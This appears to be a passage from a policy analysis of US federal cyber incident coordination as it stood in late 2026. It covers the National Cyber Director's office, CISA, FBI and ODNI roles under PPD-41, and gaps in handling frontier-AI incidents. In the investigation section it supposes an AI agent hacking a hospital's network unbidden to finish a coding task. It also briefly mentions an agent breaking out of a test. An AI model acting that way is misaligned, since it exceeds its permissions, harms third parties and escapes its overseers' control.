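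The White House budget office also supervises federal cybersecurity. Inglis dealt with this overlap by having Chris DeRusha serve as both the budget office's chief information security officer and one of his own deputies, which made the two offices unlikely to send agencies conflicting instructions about their networks.

### The 2023 strategy and what came of it

The office's best-known product is the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Inglis led the drafting but left in February, so his deputy Kemba Walden was acting director when the White House released it. The strategy mainly aimed to shift the burden of security from households, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best able to carry it. For example, it proposed making software companies legally liable when they sell products without taking reasonable care over security, but Congress has not passed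 such a law.

The strategy differed from earlier ones in its follow-up. In July 2023, Walden's office published an implementation plan with 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a quarter when it was due. This directly addressed GAO's 2020 complaint, because anyone could now look up which agency had promised to do something and whether it was late. The second version of the plan, published in May 2024, had 100 initiatives. According to the office, agencies had finished 33 of the 36 that were already due.

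That is a high completion rate, but completing an initiative often meant publishing a document or setting up a working group. GAO reviewed the strategy again in February 2024 and found that it had no measures of results and no cost estimates. An agency could finish every task on time without anyone knowing whether hospitals were getting hacked less often. The office rejected the recommendation on costs. It agreed to work on the measures, though its staff thought them unrealistic at that stage. They had a point, because nobody had a reliable count of attacks, and nobody has one now because CISA still hasn't issued its reporting rule.

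The budget review also had some effect. Each summer from 2022 to 2024, the director and the budget office sent agencies a joint memorandum on cyber spending priorities. The director can't make an agency follow it, but the budget office can cut the agency's request, so agencies had a reason to comply. Inglis and Coker were most effective when they worked with someone who had the power they lacked.

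The directors also had limited time. The Senate confirmed Coker, a former CIA and NSA official, in December 2023, ten months after Inglis left. Coker left when Trump returned to office in January 2025. By early December 2026, the post had gone without a confirmed director for roughly a third of its existence.

### Cairncross and AI

Trump chose Sean Cairncross in February 2025, and the Senate confirmed him that August. Cairncross had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and had run the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a federal foreign aid agency. He had no technical background. Trump's National Security Council had no cyber deputy of Neuberger's rank in 2025, so Cairncross at first faced less competition there than Inglis and Coker had.

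In March 2026 his office produced Trump's seven-page cyber strategy (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). It promised to stop attackers before they got into American networks, stay ahead in AI and update federal systems. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto 2026) describes some small practical programmes he also started. After hackers had attacked water systems, his office offered Texan utilities help with their security. It also began a six-month trial to help rural hospitals in South Carolina replace old equipment and keep critical care going after an attack. These programmes are sensible for organisations that can't afford a security team, but they are closer to CISA's work than to anything in section 1752.

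AI took up a growing share of the job. According to Otto, Cairncross helped shape a June 2026 executive order that asked leading AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for government testing before release. He was also to co-lead a group tracking a nonbinding security commitment by the major laboratories. Over the summer, after Commerce Department export controls had in effect taken Anthropic's models offline, he held technical meetings with the company's leaders.

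No law had clearly put him in charge of this area. Section 1752 covers emerging technology that could improve or weaken cybersecurity, which plainly includes an AI model that finds software flaws. But the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the president's own advisers had equally good claims, and the statute gives the director no way to win a dispute over them except by persuading the president.

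Cairncross seems to have lost the contest over who is in charge of AI security. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, writes that he had once been a close ally of Trump but fell from favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security. It isn't obvious what they disagreed about, since Cairncross argued in public that security measures should not slow AI development, which was close to Trump's own position. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the government's approach to AI. Cameron and Volz (2026), in *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down*, reported that Cairncross then appeared to be increasingly left out of the discussions.

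His office was also losing people. Thomas Lind, his head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Other senior staff left after the executive order, including an adviser who had taken part in the early negotiations. In an office with a few dozen staff and no authority over staff elsewhere, such losses can remove most of the expertise on a subject.

### The changes of November 2026

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, so from January Trump will need Democratic votes in the Senate to confirm anyone. On 19 November, during a run of technology outages at companies and federal agencies, news came out that Cairncross was leaving.

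Reporters heard two accounts of why Cairncross left. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the departure was amicable. Two sources told them that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving now so that the Senate could confirm a successor before the Democrats took over. Within hours, two White House officials said that Stephen Miller, Trump's new chief of staff, had pushed him out. One said that Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job", according to Hanson (2026), in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*. A Fox Business correspondent reported that he had been fired.

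Both versions may be partly true, since an official who knows the chief of staff wants him gone has good reason to leave politely. The second version explains more of the facts. Cairncross had lost his influence over AI the month before. He had been close to Susie Wiles, Miller's predecessor, and three days before the news he was still appearing as director at a conference in California.

Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director the same day. She was much better qualified on paper, having led security at Unilever, Estée Lauder and Barclays Africa and held senior cybersecurity jobs at Siemens and Hewlett Packard. The Senate had also confirmed her for the Pentagon post about a year earlier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio publicly congratulated her.

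Kirsten Davies was acting director for four days. On 23 November the White House announced that Trump would nominate her for the permanent job, because of what an official called "overwhelming support" from industry and across government (Starks, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*, 2026). Federal law generally bars a nominee from filling the same post temporarily, so Trump made Clayton acting director and Davies became a senior adviser in the same office. The White House sent her nomination to the Senate on 30 November (Webindia123, *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate*, 2026).

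If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will normally return the nomination, and Trump will have to submit it again to a Democratic majority. Davies would have a better chance than most of his nominees, given her career and the earlier confirmation. But Clayton could stay in the temporary job well into next year. The law on vacancies allows an acting official 210 days, which run until the middle of June, and more time while a nomination is pending.

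Clayton was already Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House's AI task force. One official now holds two critical national security roles, as Isenstadt and Curi (2026) point out in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*. In some ways, Clayton had begun the cyber job before he had the title. During the outages, Cairncross made no public appearances, while Clayton testified to a House committee on 18 November and gave three television interviews the following Sunday.

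There is a reasonable case for the appointment. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) cites a senior official who said that Clayton's other work overlaps with cybersecurity and that Clayton intends to stay only until the Senate confirms Davies. He also has the president's confidence, which Cairncross had lost, and that may matter more than technical knowledge in a post without powers of command. But the White House could hardly claim to be fixing a lack of credentials, because Clayton is a lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the cyber experience it cited was mainly his leadership of the task force, which was less than two months old.

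The more serious problem is that ODNI is one of the three lead agencies under PPD-41. Suppose intelligence agencies have found a foreign government's hackers inside a bank and want to keep watching them, while CISA wants to warn other banks at once. The National Cyber Director should make sure both sides are heard, but the current director, Clayton, also leads the intelligence agencies. Congress barred the National Cyber Director from directing intelligence operations, presumably to keep the post out of them, but Clayton has authority over intelligence through his other job. He also puts together the intelligence agencies' budget, so in reviewing agencies' cyber budgets he would be reviewing some of his own work. Even if he handles all of this scrupulously, the FBI and CISA would have some reason to doubt his neutrality.

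### Weak design or little use?

Former officials mostly blame Trump. One told Sabin that the country has "no cyber leadership team in place because of the constant turnover". Another, formerly at CISA, thought the change could give Clayton more influence over federal cyber decisions and concentrate authority in the White House. The critics are anonymous, and at least some served in agencies that Trump has cut, so they are not neutral. But the turnover is easy to verify. ODNI had spent part of the summer under an acting director on loan from a housing agency, and CISA has no confirmed director.

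Biden did not make full use of the post of National Cyber Director. He put Neuberger in charge of current incidents before he had nominated a director, and he left the office to acting directors for ten months in 2023, while the office was trying to launch its main piece of work. A president who wanted the director to run the response to serious incidents could have made the director chair of the Cyber Response Group through a one-page order, without a new law.

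The office's record also suggests that its strength depends on the president's support. Under the same statute, Section 1752, it tracked 100 initiatives across the government in 2024 but was shrinking and short of experts in 2026, after presidential support had changed.

The office's design is still partly to blame, because neither Biden nor Trump had to break or change any rule to send the important work elsewhere. If the director had been required to certify agencies' cyber budgets, a president who sidelined the office would have had to deal with missing certifications every year. If the law had made the director chair of the Cyber Response Group, Biden would have had to work around a statute to give Neuberger responsibility for incidents.

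On balance, the office declined more because of the presidents' choices than because of its design, but the design better explains why it played such a small part in incidents. Even in 2023 and 2024, when the office was at its strongest, the director did not run the response to any attack. More backing from Biden might have let Inglis or Coker chair meetings on the response, but they still could not have ordered the FBI to hand over a decryption key or CISA to send engineers. Congress had decided in 2020 that it did not want anyone below the president to have that power. For incidents, creating the position therefore added a better-prepared coordinator to PPD-41 without changing its basic arrangement.

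Even a stronger statute could not have made a president take the director's advice. But it could have barred the heads of the lead agencies from serving as acting director, which would have kept the coordinator separate from the agencies being coordinated. Trump would still have had hundreds of other Senate-confirmed officials to choose from.

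## How much of the arrangement still works in late 2026?

PPD-41 appears to still be in force. No public order seems to have replaced it, and in September 2026 the FBI cited it in a new cyber strategy as the basis for leading threat response. When the Trump administration revoked other cyber directives, it named them. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* of June 2026 rescinded two older directives on the security of military and intelligence systems. A president could revoke PPD-41 in secret, but the FBI probably wouldn't then rely on it in a public strategy.

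Parts of the text are out of date, though. The annex gives the chair of the Cyber Response Group to an official whose post has not existed since 2018, and the directive assigns intelligence support to a centre that ODNI decided in August 2025 to dismantle. Agencies can work around outdated names if they still have the people to do each job.

### Intelligence support without CTIIC

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, broke up the centre, CTIIC, as part of "ODNI 2.0", a plan to shrink her office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. CTIIC's core functions and experts were to move elsewhere in ODNI, to the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, and to Mission Integration, which coordinates their work on particular subjects.

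In its fact sheet, ODNI gave two reasons: staff at the Council already monitored cyber threats, which made the centre redundant, and many other executive branch bodies coordinated cyber issues. ODNI expected to save about $10 million a year, less than 1.5% of the plan's total.

The first reason has some merit. CTIIC mostly combined what other agencies had collected, and having two groups of analysts read the same reports in the same office is an obvious place to save money. But besides monitoring, CTIIC had to coordinate new collection and put secret findings into a form that victims could read. The Council mainly writes for policymakers, whose needs are quite different from those of a hospital that has lost its patient records. The second reason is odd, because the Obama administration had created the centre in response to the number of bodies involved.

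The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security* describes two CTIIC programmes that the closure put at risk. Under Sentinel Horizon, the centre negotiated a single contract for commercial threat intelligence and shared the results with the intelligence agencies and civilian departments. If each department now buys its own, the government will lose some of the $10 million again. The other programme, CI3, gave infrastructure operators a monthly classified briefing. Three of the centre's most senior leaders had left earlier in 2025, so it was already weaker before Gabbard's announcement.

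Former officials made a broader complaint in Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers*, saying that coordination among CTIIC, the FBI and others had helped uncover Salt Typhoon and that agencies would now be more likely to miss clues. Some of them may have been defending their own work, and Salt Typhoon is a mixed example, since CISA tracked the hackers under another name before anyone connected the two campaigns. It is harder to dismiss their claim that some allied intelligence services were sharing less with the United States, mostly because they no longer knew whom to call, a problem American companies also complained about before 2016.

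The Council's cyber office seems to have inherited much of the work. In ODNI's job advertisement *Deputy National Intelligence Officer Job in McLean, VA*, the office sought a deputy to "oversee national cyber intelligence issues" and manage its programme and purchasing. These duties resemble those of the National Intelligence Manager for Cyber, who ran one of the four offices that ODNI used to list within CTIIC. Another of the four handled partnerships. Public information does not show who took over that office's work, whether the monthly briefings continue or how many of the centre's staff moved to the Council. ODNI is still the lead agency, so a Cyber UCG would include someone from intelligence, but outsiders cannot tell who that would be or how much support they would have.

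Gabbard did not need Congress's permission to close CTIIC. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had recommended that Congress write the centre into law and give it more money. Congress provided the money but never passed the law. A statute might have saved little more than the name, since officials told Defense One that ODNI could not close its counterintelligence centre without Congress but could still cut it until almost nothing was left. A law that made a named official responsible for providing intelligence to victims would have been harder to get around than one that only kept the office open.

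### CISA after the cuts

CISA began 2025 with about 3,400 employees and ended the year with roughly 2,400, after buyouts and layoffs. It is now trying to replace many of them. In November 2026, acting director Nick Andersen said that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance and that he planned to hire at least 600 more, Sabin reported. If all of these hires join, the agency will be close to its old size.

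CISA will take longer to recover its old ability. Clearances are slow, and new engineers need time to learn what normal traffic looks like on a federal network before they can notice anything strange. Buyouts also tend to attract the staff who can most easily find another job, often the people security companies want. Headcount is a crude measure because it includes employees who advise on chemical security or bomb threats, and it doesn't show how many teams CISA could send to victims on the same day.

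CISA has no permanent leader either. Jen Easterly, its last Senate-confirmed director, left in January 2025. Trump's current nominee is Mike LoSapio, the top security executive at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to hold up the nomination after LoSapio made remarks about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. After his hearing in November, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Sabin that LoSapio was "completely lacking in the independence and objectivity" the job requires. Senator Elissa Slotkin complained that he had not made the case for more resources. CISA said it fully supported LoSapio and praised his technical expertise and experience.

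An acting director can send engineers to a hacked company just as a confirmed one can, but the lack of a confirmed director matters more in a dispute. If the FBI wants to keep a decryption key for two more weeks, somebody from CISA has to argue for the victims in front of cabinet officials, and Andersen has said he will go wherever the administration wants him once the Senate confirms a director. CISA has also been missing from some of those discussions. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible part in the task force.

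Congress may also want to narrow CISA's role. Senator James Lankford, who is likely to become the senior Republican on the committee that oversees CISA, said the agency should help federal agencies find weaknesses, install patches and choose technology. That work is useful, but CISA can already give civilian agencies orders about their networks. The work would bring little direct benefit to private victims, whom CISA can only advise.

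### The FBI

The FBI has kept more of its 2016 role than the other two lead agencies have. Its September 2026 strategy describes threat response much as PPD-41 does. The bureau wants to judge its success by seizures of attackers' money, servers and tools as well as by arrests, since many attackers live in countries that will not hand them over.

The strategy's section on supporting victims says the FBI wants to reach them quickly after an attack, bring them specialised help, share threat intelligence urgently and make reporting easier. Some of this was always part of threat response. But the more help the FBI provides, the closer it comes to doing CISA's job, and with CISA short of staff, victims may well be glad of it. The bureau already did work of CISA's kind in 2021, when it removed web shells from private Exchange servers. The risk is that the agency helping victims would also have a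 reason to delay that help. The FBI plans more joint, sequenced operations against criminals, and it was planning an operation of that general kind when it withheld the Kaseya decryption key.

In *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*, DiMolfetta (2026) also reports that the Justice Department is working on rules to let private companies take a larger part in hacking criminal groups. PPD-41 was not designed for this. A company that wipes a gang's server could destroy evidence the FBI needs or reveal that the FBI was watching, so the bureau would have to coordinate with companies as well as with other agencies.

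It is much less clear who is available to carry out the strategy. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the FBI's budget by about $545 million, or around 5%, but that figure does not show what happened to cyber work. According to figures Senator Mark Warner released that October, nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on immigration enforcement. Defense One reported that the FBI had reassigned specialists in money laundering and foreign election interference. A former official also told the publication that an acquaintance had called the FBI about a counterintelligence case and learned that the whole office was out patrolling Washington.

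These reports are from 2025, and none gives the number of cyber agents. But the money-laundering specialists matter to cyber cases, because investigators recover ransoms by following payments, as they did in the Colonial Pipeline case. There is too little public evidence to say whether the FBI has more or fewer people working on intrusions than in 2024.

### The response plan

CISA does not appear to have published a final version of the response plan it drafted in December 2024, so the official plan is still the one that DHS wrote in 2016, two years before CISA existed. CISA stopped taking public comments on the draft on 14 February 2025, according to its *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*.

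The delay probably matters less to the FBI and CISA than to everyone else, because their staff have worked together on real incidents since 2016 and already know whom to contact. A water company in Ohio, or a new official at the Department of Health and Human Services who has never attended a Cyber UCG, needs the document to find the right people. CISA also wrote the draft before its own cuts and before ODNI dismantled CTIIC, so the agencies would now have to rewrite parts of it to match their current staff.

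### The outages of November 2026

For about a week in mid-November, the government had to work out whether a series of failures was an attack. Microsoft, the banks and the NSA all had trouble, but the most visible failure came on Friday 13 November, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, halted takeoffs across the country.

The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy made the decision to stop flights. Mitchell (2026), in *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*, reports that the stop lasted four hours and was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) gives its length as about five hours.

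FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the fullest explanation on 1 December, which NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports. It went roughly as follows:

1. On 21 October a technician for L3Harris, a federal contractor, tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. The technician returned on 13 November. The main fibre-optic line had a fault that made the connection unstable, so the router would not configure properly.
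3. The technician forced the change through.
4. A flood of signals then overloaded an old copper backup line and spread through the network until it shut down.

L3Harris instead blamed two types of router that did not work together, and said that a recent upgrade from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The two accounts are compatible, but each suits whoever gave it. Bedford's account had a contractor making the crucial mistake on worn-out equipment, when the administration had just raised its request for air traffic funding from $30 billion to $50 billion. No independent body has yet published a review.

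Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the NSA failure to maintenance on PHP, a common programming language for websites, and the network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. To explain the failures as a group, officials told Congress that systems are old and that organisations are patching them faster because AI has become good at finding flaws. That is plausible for the week as a whole, but it does not explain any particular bank's trouble.

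PPD-41's three lead agencies took part. FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told a House committee on 18 November that the bureau's cyber teams had worked on the failures "from day one" and found no sign of malicious activity. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Clayton and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin testified beside Raia and agreed with him. The agencies performed reasonably well. The White House had said on the first night that it saw no sign of a "nefarious act", and nothing has since contradicted it.

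Officials were much worse at informing the public. Duffy and Mullin explained the ground stop differently, and Mullin said on television that AI might have been responsible, citing conversations with technology executives he did not name. He told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries were not involved. Andersen, who runs CISA, the agency that leads asset response, said it had found no malicious activity behind the ground stop but otherwise referred a reporter to Mullin and Duffy, according to Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*. Andersen referred a question about the NSA to the Defense Department, which was correct because PPD-41 leaves military and intelligence networks to the officials who own them. But nobody, including Cairncross, was clearly speaking for the government as a whole.

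No official seems to have announced a Cyber UCG for any of the failures, but agencies can form one without telling anybody, so the public doesn't know whether they did. There was a reasonable case for forming one over the ground stop alone, since PPD-41 covers failures without an attacker and halting the nation's flights has a demonstrable effect on the economy. But the FAA owned the network and could repair it with its contractor. The case was stronger by 17 November, when failures had also occurred at the banks and the NSA and officials could not yet rule out a connection. If a Cyber UCG did meet in private, it failed to keep the government's public statements consistent, which is one of its jobs.

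## Who does the comparable work for frontier AI now?

No public order names lead agencies for AI incidents. PPD-41 still applies when an AI incident is also a cyber incident, for example when thieves copy a model's weights from a developer's servers. The FBI, CISA and ODNI would then have the same roles as in any other cyber incident. For other AI incidents, officials would have to agree on roles after the incident had started.

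| Job | Office that could do it | Legal basis | Does it have the job for AI incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating | FBI | Federal criminal law | Partly, for crimes that people commit with AI |
| Technical help | CISA, with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | CISA's founding law; voluntary agreements with developers | Only CISA, and only for cyber incidents |
| Intelligence | ODNI, with the NSA | Intelligence laws and presidential directives | Only for cyber incidents |
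| Coordination | Cyber Response Group or the Super Intelligence Force | PPD-41 for the group; a presidential announcement for the force | The group for cyber incidents; the force not in anything announced |

Most of the government's instructions on AI security come from two documents, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The plan is a list of recommendations, while the order binds agencies and sets deadlines. Neither names anyone to lead the response to an AI incident.

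### Investigation

The FBI would almost certainly investigate a serious AI incident. Its main tool is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing this law and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers or use AI agents to take data for an unlawful purpose.

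That is the closest anyone has come to assigning threat response for AI, but it covers only crimes. Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, without being told to, while trying to finish a programming task. The FBI could open a case, since at first it would not know whether a person was directing the agent. But the hacking law generally requires prosecutors to show that somebody acted knowingly or intentionally. If investigators found no such person, the case could end before anyone learned why the agent did it. Trump gave no other office the job of finding out.

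The order sets no deadline or target for these prosecutions, so it is hard to tell whether the Justice Department has changed anything.

### Technical help

CISA is the obvious agency to help the victims. Its orders to civilian federal agencies can take effect quickly. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a remote-access product after the maker disclosed a critical flaw, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS 2025). CISA could presumably also order agencies to disconnect an AI model that somebody had tampered with, but the developer and its private customers could ignore the order.

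CISA's engineers know more about networks than about AI models. They can help a hospital rebuild its servers, but they may not be able to tell whether someone has altered a model's weights or why an agent ignored its instructions. The government's main civilian source of expertise on AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in mid-2025. Its staff test leading models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking. NIST writes standards and does not normally regulate, so CAISI depends on developers to give it access to their models.

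CAISI is also small. CNAS estimated that CAISI's share of NIST's 2025 budget was between $10 million and $20 million, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million for 2026. CNAS proposed raising CAISI's budget to $59.2 million, enough for 100 staff. Only ten of them would be cyber experts, so even at that size, CAISI would probably struggle to handle two serious incidents at once.

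The White House's Action Plan gives CAISI an indirect role in incident response. CAISI is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that responders' standards, methods and equipment take account of AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable tools that responders take to a victim's site. This is a sensible use of a small office, since private security firms and CISA would do most of the site visits anyway. But nobody has given CAISI's own staff the job of going on site when a developer asks for help.

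AI developers also lack a sector agency of their own. Under PPD-41, such agencies judge how an incident will affect an industry, as the Energy Department did for fuel supplies after the Colonial attack. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August 2026 report that called for an AI sector with CISA in charge, which would give developers access to more federal services and tools. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that he expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because CISA already looks after the information technology sector and could treat AI developers as part of it, but there has been no public decision that the companies could plan around.

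### Intelligence

If an AI incident counted as a cyber incident, ODNI would supply intelligence on it, probably with much of that intelligence coming from the NSA, as it did after SolarWinds. The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to help the military and its contractors protect their AI systems and to study how foreign governments might attack or steal them.

Trump gave the agency a much larger role in the June order. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump also specified that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

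The results would help in an emergency, because if thieves stole a model that the NSA had tested, officials would already know roughly what the thieves could do with it. But the order doesn't require any developer, even one that let the NSA test its model, to report a theft or to tell anyone that an agent has broken out of a test.

It is also unclear which of the three agencies would do most of the testing. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, lists this among its main questions about the order and describes CISA as "in tatters". The Trump administration has forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting the agency's budget by another $700 million. The deadline for the process was 1 August, but the work is classified, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the agencies met it.

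The order also moved work away from CAISI. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to lead the government's evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. The order does not name CAISI, and NIST is one of several offices that the three agencies consult. There is a fair case for the change, because the NSA knows far more about offensive hacking and can test models on secret techniques. But CAISI already had a role with developers, so after an incident a company might have to deal with two sets of government testers, one of which could not tell the company much about its findings.

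### What came of the plans

In January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, the first federal guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. It explains how AI companies and others can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses to the agency. CISA wrote it after two exercises in 2024. The first brought together the FBI, the NSA and ODNI with companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and officials from four allied countries observed. CISA has therefore practised with some of the agencies and companies it would need in a real incident, though many of its staff have since left.

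The White House went further in the Action Plan, at least on paper. CNAS (2025) published the plan's text with comments by its staff. The section on incidents starts from the possibility that AI systems will fail and disrupt critical services, so it isn't limited to attacks. Besides CAISI's work with industry, it has two main recommendations:

- CISA should revise its response playbooks, the instructions that federal agencies follow after a cyber incident, to cover AI. Agencies' security chiefs would have to consult their chief AI officers, privacy officials and CAISI.
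- The Defense Department, DHS and ODNI should encourage people to share information about weaknesses in AI systems.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. ISACs are associations through which companies in an industry warn each other about threats, and most work closely with the government.

Progress was slow. In November 2025 CNAS still treated the revised playbooks as work to be done. It urged CISA to involve the AI companies, which would probably notice an incident before any agency did. The plan was already six months old when Nick Andersen of CISA said, on 3 February 2026 (the date CyberScoop gives), that a draft memo on the AI-ISAC was still circulating among the agencies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that there was no timeline for opening the AI-ISAC. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies would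 not feel they needed to set up "a separate, parallel group". His worry was reasonable, since the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC to cover a technology instead of an industry, and its members would overlap with those of every other ISAC.

Around the same time, officials promised an AI security collaboration framework, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*.

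The government moved faster when it had a deadline. Trump's June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks the flaws found and helps distribute patches. The White House launched it in mid-July, less than two weeks late, as Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* and Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) report. The Treasury was an unusual choice to lead it because helping companies fix flaws is normally CISA's job. CISA and the NSA have only a consulting role.

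CISA's main task under the order was to issue directives and guidance for defending civilian agencies' networks. It also had to help small organisations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Nine days after Trump signed the order, CISA still did not know whether it would get such a model itself. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials were considering letting the agency use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding unknown software flaws, to scan federal networks.

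The government has done more to find flaws before an attack than to prepare for the days after one. Those priorities are defensible, since AI was finding so many flaws. Morgan Peirce of CNAS warned in 2025 that the incident proposals were "welcome but insufficient", because government and industry mostly exchanged information and seldom planned or trained together. The clearinghouse also mainly exchanges information. Companies can send it software flaws, but a developer whose model has been stolen needs people who have already agreed what to do.

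### The Super Intelligence Force

The nearest thing to a coordinator for AI is a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. It followed a meeting the week before with the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Trump said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself.

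Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the AI task force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) instead describes Clayton and Ferguson as co-leaders. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, now Stephen Miller.

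Trump gave the force the broad purpose of keeping America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. Geller writes that it is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Three days before the announcement, Cairncross was still publicly setting out the government's approach to AI security and calling for closer work with industry, according to Starks (2026) in *National cyber director*.

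The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle the technology, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports. If the count began that day, the time runs out on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, on three kinds of risk:

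- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- the control of AI models and accountability for them

The third topic comes closest to an AI agent that acts without instructions, a case the June order leaves out. But the report will advise on risks, and officials would still have to turn that advice into roles and procedures.

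On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. Encouragement seems a weak tool. Finishing CISA's overdue reporting rule would do more than asking again for voluntary reports, though the rule would cover attacks on these operators and not necessarily an incident inside an AI company.

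The force's membership is well suited to writing policy but much less suited to responding to an emergency. Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies, Michael knows the military's needs and Kupor can help agencies hire technical staff. In an emergency, the force would have to bring in the FBI and CISA before it could arrange much of a response, because ODNI is the only one of PPD-41's three lead agencies with a named representative.

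### CISA's absence

CISA's absence from the list of AI task force members that Trump announced has drawn the most criticism. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warned that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators, which include thousands of water companies, hospitals and local utilities. CISA has spent years getting to know these operators, and the members' agencies mostly have not.

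The task force says it will make sure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, and it has asked for advice on critical infrastructure. That answers the charge of neglecting security, but it doesn't explain how the task force will reach a small water company without CISA, the agency whose job is to advise such companies. CISA may be contributing in private, and a group with a 120-day deadline has some reason to stay small.

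CISA's weakness may be part of the explanation. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026), former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel said that CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding. He said it now lacked "the bench strength" to join the discussion. Jen Easterly, CISA's former director, wanted the agency to work directly with AI developers, cloud providers and software companies to find and fix the worst flaws. Both may be right, but leaving CISA out of the discussion makes the problem worse, because its staff will know less about the government's AI plans when they have to help carry them out in an incident.

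### One person in three posts

Since late November, Clayton has been acting National Cyber Director as well as intelligence director and head of the task force. Combining the last two posts was already unusual. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that an intelligence director would be leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

The arrangement could save time. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a leading model and the NSA picks up signs of it abroad. With three officials, ODNI would pass the report to the National Cyber Director and the AI lead, who would each consult their staff and then try to agree on what to tell the president. Clayton can do all of this in one meeting. He can also press the intelligence agencies for an unclassified version of the report to give the developer, whose executives he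 should already know through the task force. This might save a day, which matters because a thief can copy the weights again in hours.

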